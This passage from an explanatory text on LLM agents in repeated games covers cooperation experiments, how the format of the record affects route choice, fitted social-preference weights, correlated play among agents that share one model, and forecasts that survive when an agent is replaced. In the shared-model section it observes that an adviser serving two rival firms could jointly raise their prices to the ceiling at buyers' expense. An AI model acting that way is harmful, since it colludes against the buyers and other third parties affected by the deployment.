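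In the experiments, two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played five games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about sales promotions. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds and had 20 runs per method. The table shows how often play in rounds 190–200 matched the target.

| Method | Any equilibrium action | A named cooperative path | The same path, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
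| Answer directly | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predict the next action, then reply | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Sample a strategy, then plan | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

The difference between the last two methods supports the claim that long-run cooperation requires planning beyond the next round. It is weaker evidence that agents would find such cooperation by themselves, because the prompt described the cooperative strategy and told each agent to expect the other to follow it. The successful method also added a procedure that simulated future rounds to compare candidate strategies. All five games have pure equilibria, so the experiments don't show what happens in games where best replies only cycle.

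### The record agents see and the payoffs they act on

The format of the record can affect behaviour even in a game with an obvious best action. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 sessions of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, choose routes through a small road network for 40 rounds. In one version, a bridge adds a third route. Under the paper's cost functions, this route costs a driver at least 30 less than either alternative, whatever the others do. Rationalizability, curb sets and sinks therefore each predict that all 18 agents will take it.

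| Record shown to the agents | Average number on the bridge route |
|---|---|
| Full chat, payoffs, everyone's routes | 4.7 |
| Summary, payoffs, everyone's routes | 10.9 |
| Full chat, regret, own routes only | 17.5 |
| Summary, regret, own routes only | 17.7 |

Regret here is the best route's payoff in a round minus the payoff of the agent's route. Average regret was 13.8 for Exp3 and 14.8 for human subjects in an earlier experiment. The game's payoffs were the same throughout, so a forecaster who knew only the game would have been nearly right for two of these deployments and badly wrong for another.

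Summaries and less information about others brought play closer to the one-round equilibrium, as in the pricing ablations. GPT-4o is an old model, so the exact numbers may not hold for current models.

An agent may also act as if it had different payoffs from those in the table. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, fitted such effective payoffs to the choices of agents based on Gemini Pro. Their formula is

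Vᵢ = πᵢ + θᵢ Σ πⱼ − (γᵢ/2) Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²,

where πᵢ is the agent's own payoff, x is the quantity an agent chooses and the sums run over the other agents. The weight θᵢ measures concern for the others' payoffs, which the agent has to guess, and γᵢ measures the wish to stay close to their choices.

In one two-player game, each agent picks a quantity, and a higher total lowers both agents' payoffs per unit. The equilibrium quantity is 5, and the quantity that maximises joint payoff is 3.75. When agent 1 lowered its quantity from 5 to 4 while the other stayed at 5, the fitted weight was

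θ₁ = (15 − 2 · 4 − 5)/5 = 0.4.

By round 5 both agents were choosing 3.75, which corresponds to a weight of 1. The fitted weight fell to zero after the researchers made the opponent raise its quantity in round 6, then returned to 1 after the opponent showed restraint for one round. It fell again towards the end of the game.

These weights describe the choices but may not cause them. Each choice gives one equation for two unknowns, θ and γ, so the researchers had to set one from other evidence. The results come from few runs, and the prompt in the researchers' other game recommended cooperation and punishment. When Yao and colleagues told agents to maximise only the current round's payoff, play went to the Nash equilibrium.

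Shifting weights don't necessarily change the closed sets. Suppose both players in the four-by-four game add θ times the other's payoff to their own, with θ at least 0. Every effective payoff inside the nine-profile block is then at least −1 − θ, while playing action 4 against actions 1 to 3 gives −2 − 2θ. The block therefore stays closed under better replies for every such θ, even if θ changes from round to round. Play inside the block does change, because each move along the six-profile cycle now raises the moving player's effective payoff by 1 − θ. At θ = 1, the players have no reason to keep moving around the cycle.

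### One model for several players

When several players use the same model, their choices may coincide even if the sessions exchange no messages. Goodyear and colleagues' network without the bridge has two equally good roads, and in equilibrium nine of the 18 agents take each. When the agents received the full chat, most tended to choose the same road in a given round, so the less crowded road carried only about 15% of them on average. When they received summaries, it carried about 40%, close to the 41% expected if each agent chose independently by tossing a fair coin.

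A forecaster should therefore allow for correlated beliefs about players who share a model, as sCURB sets do. If the model also pursues its users' joint interest, closure under single-player replies no longer guarantees that play stays in the set. No sequence of single-player better replies leads from (1,1) to (4,4), but a shared model can move both players there at once, and both gain. Such joint moves don't lead away from (4,4), because every other profile gives both players a lower payoff.

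In the price game, joint moves have the opposite effect on the prediction. Each firm earns 6.5 per period at the strict equilibrium, which is the only sink, and 130 at the ceiling. An adviser that serves both firms could therefore raise both profits, at buyers' expense, by moving the firms together from the equilibrium to the ceiling.

### Replacing one agent

Suppose play in the four-by-four game has long been in the nine-profile block, and an operator then replaces Column's agent with a new version but keeps Row's agent the same. Subsequent play depends on the probability q that the new version plays action 4.

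| q | Effect on Row |
|---|---|
| Below 1/5 | Each of actions 1 to 3 pays more than action 4 |
| Between 1/5 and 1/3 | The best of actions 1 to 3 pays more than action 4, but a worse one may not |
| Between 1/3 and 3/7 | The best reply depends on how Column divides the remaining probability |
| Above 3/7 | Action 4 is the only best reply, whatever else Column plays |

If q is below 1/5 and the new version is also a regularized learner, play returns to the block. If the new version keeps q at 10%, Row stays with actions 1 to 3, but one round in ten still ends in miscoordination.

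In the middle range of q, Row's best action depends on how Column divides the remaining probability among actions 1 to 3. At q = 0.4, action 4 gives Row −0.4. If Column divides the other 60% evenly, actions 1 to 3 each give Row −0.8, so Row prefers action 4. If Column puts all of it on action 1, Row's action 1 gives −0.2 and is better than action 4.

Above 3/7, the outcome depends on how long the new version keeps playing action 4. Suppose the old agents spent 1,000 rounds in the block and Row uses fictitious play. Even if Column now always plays 4, Row switches only after 500 to 750 rounds, the same delay as in the drift example. If Row instead replies to a sample of nine of the last 18 rounds, it needs at most 13 rounds to switch. By then, at most five older rounds remain in memory, so every sample includes at least four rounds of action 4, which makes action 4 Row's best reply.

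A new version that learns only from its own payoffs would probably abandon action 4 long before a Row player with a long record switched to it. Suppose both agents follow the replicator dynamic, Row's probability of action 4 is one in a million, and the new version starts at q = 0.6. Against Row's play, action 4 earns Column at least about 1 less per unit of time than its other actions, so q drops below 1/5 within 1.8 units. Row's probability of action 4 grows less than fortyfold in that time, and play then returns to the block.

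An agent that reasons about Row's reaction could wait. Against a fictitious player with 1,000 rounds on record, it would earn −2 per round for up to 750 rounds, compared with an average of about 1/2 in the cycle. It would then earn 2 per round and make up the shortfall within another 1,250 rounds. The point-price agents showed similar patience when they kept a high price despite being undercut, although none of the pricing runs tested a replacement.

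### Forecasts that survive an update

One way to protect a forecast is to choose a set that is closed under every rule an operator might install. A curb set that contains the recent record meets this condition if every version, like Hurkens's players, chooses best replies to beliefs over that record. The new version must receive the record, since otherwise it could start with any belief.

A set that covers more learning rules may have to be larger. In the earlier variant where action 4 gives Row a payoff of −1/2 against actions 1 to 3, best-reply learners stay in the block but regularized learners can leave it. For play that starts in the block, a forecast that covers both kinds of learner must therefore include the whole game. Agents that give up payoff now to influence a rival later are even harder to cover, because closure conditions that compare payoffs within a single round don't restrict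 them.

It is not enough to check that the set is stable under each version separately. Consider two versions of an agent for the four-by-four game:

- Version A uses fictitious play.
- Version B replies to the opponent's latest action, but plays 4 if the opponent has repeated the same action for five rounds.

If both players use version A and start in the block, they never leave it. If both use version B and start at (1,1), each changes action every two rounds, so the five-round condition never applies and they follow the six-profile cycle forever. Now suppose both have used version A for a long time, and the operator switches Column to version B when Row has repeated one action for more than five rounds. Column then plays 4. This lowers the running totals of Row's first three actions equally, so Row keeps its action until action 4's total catches up. Row then switches to 4, and play stays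 at (4,4).

Switching between versions is safe if some measure of distance from the set decreases under every version and does not increase when one version replaces another. For regularized learners in continuous time, the larger of the two players' probabilities of playing action 4 is such a measure. While it is below 1/5, it falls whichever penalty the players use. An operator can therefore switch among a finite list of penalties as often as they like, as long as each new version starts from the old one's mixed strategy.

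If replacements do push play away from the set, they need to be far enough apart for play to return close to it between them. Suppose each replacement can raise either player's probability of action 4 to at most 10%. By the earlier calculation for the replicator dynamic, a gap of 5.4 units of time is enough to bring both probabilities back below 0.1%.

Nobody has a comparable guarantee for language models, so a forecaster has to estimate how a new version responds. Bichler and colleagues did this for the distribution agent that updates every 25 periods. They fitted a simple rule that keeps much of the previous distribution, favours recently profitable prices and rarely tries higher ones. In simulated games left out of the fitting, the rule's final average price differed from the agent's by 0.020 on average, or about one and a half price steps. The alternatives had errors of 0.033 to 0.074.

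The fitted rule describes one deployment in one market, and the researchers do not offer it as a model of the point-price agent. If the model, prompt or history format changed, a forecaster would have to collect new data and refit the rule. Bichler and colleagues recommend varying the opponents, the market and the interface in tests, and logging the model version, prompt, memory and observations behind each price.

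The choice of test histories matters as much as their number. If a new version never plays action 4 in 300 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability of playing it under those conditions is below 1%. But if the opponent never repeated an action five times in the trials, Version B would pass any number of them and still leave the block on its first day in use. Testers should therefore also run a new version on the records that the old version has produced.
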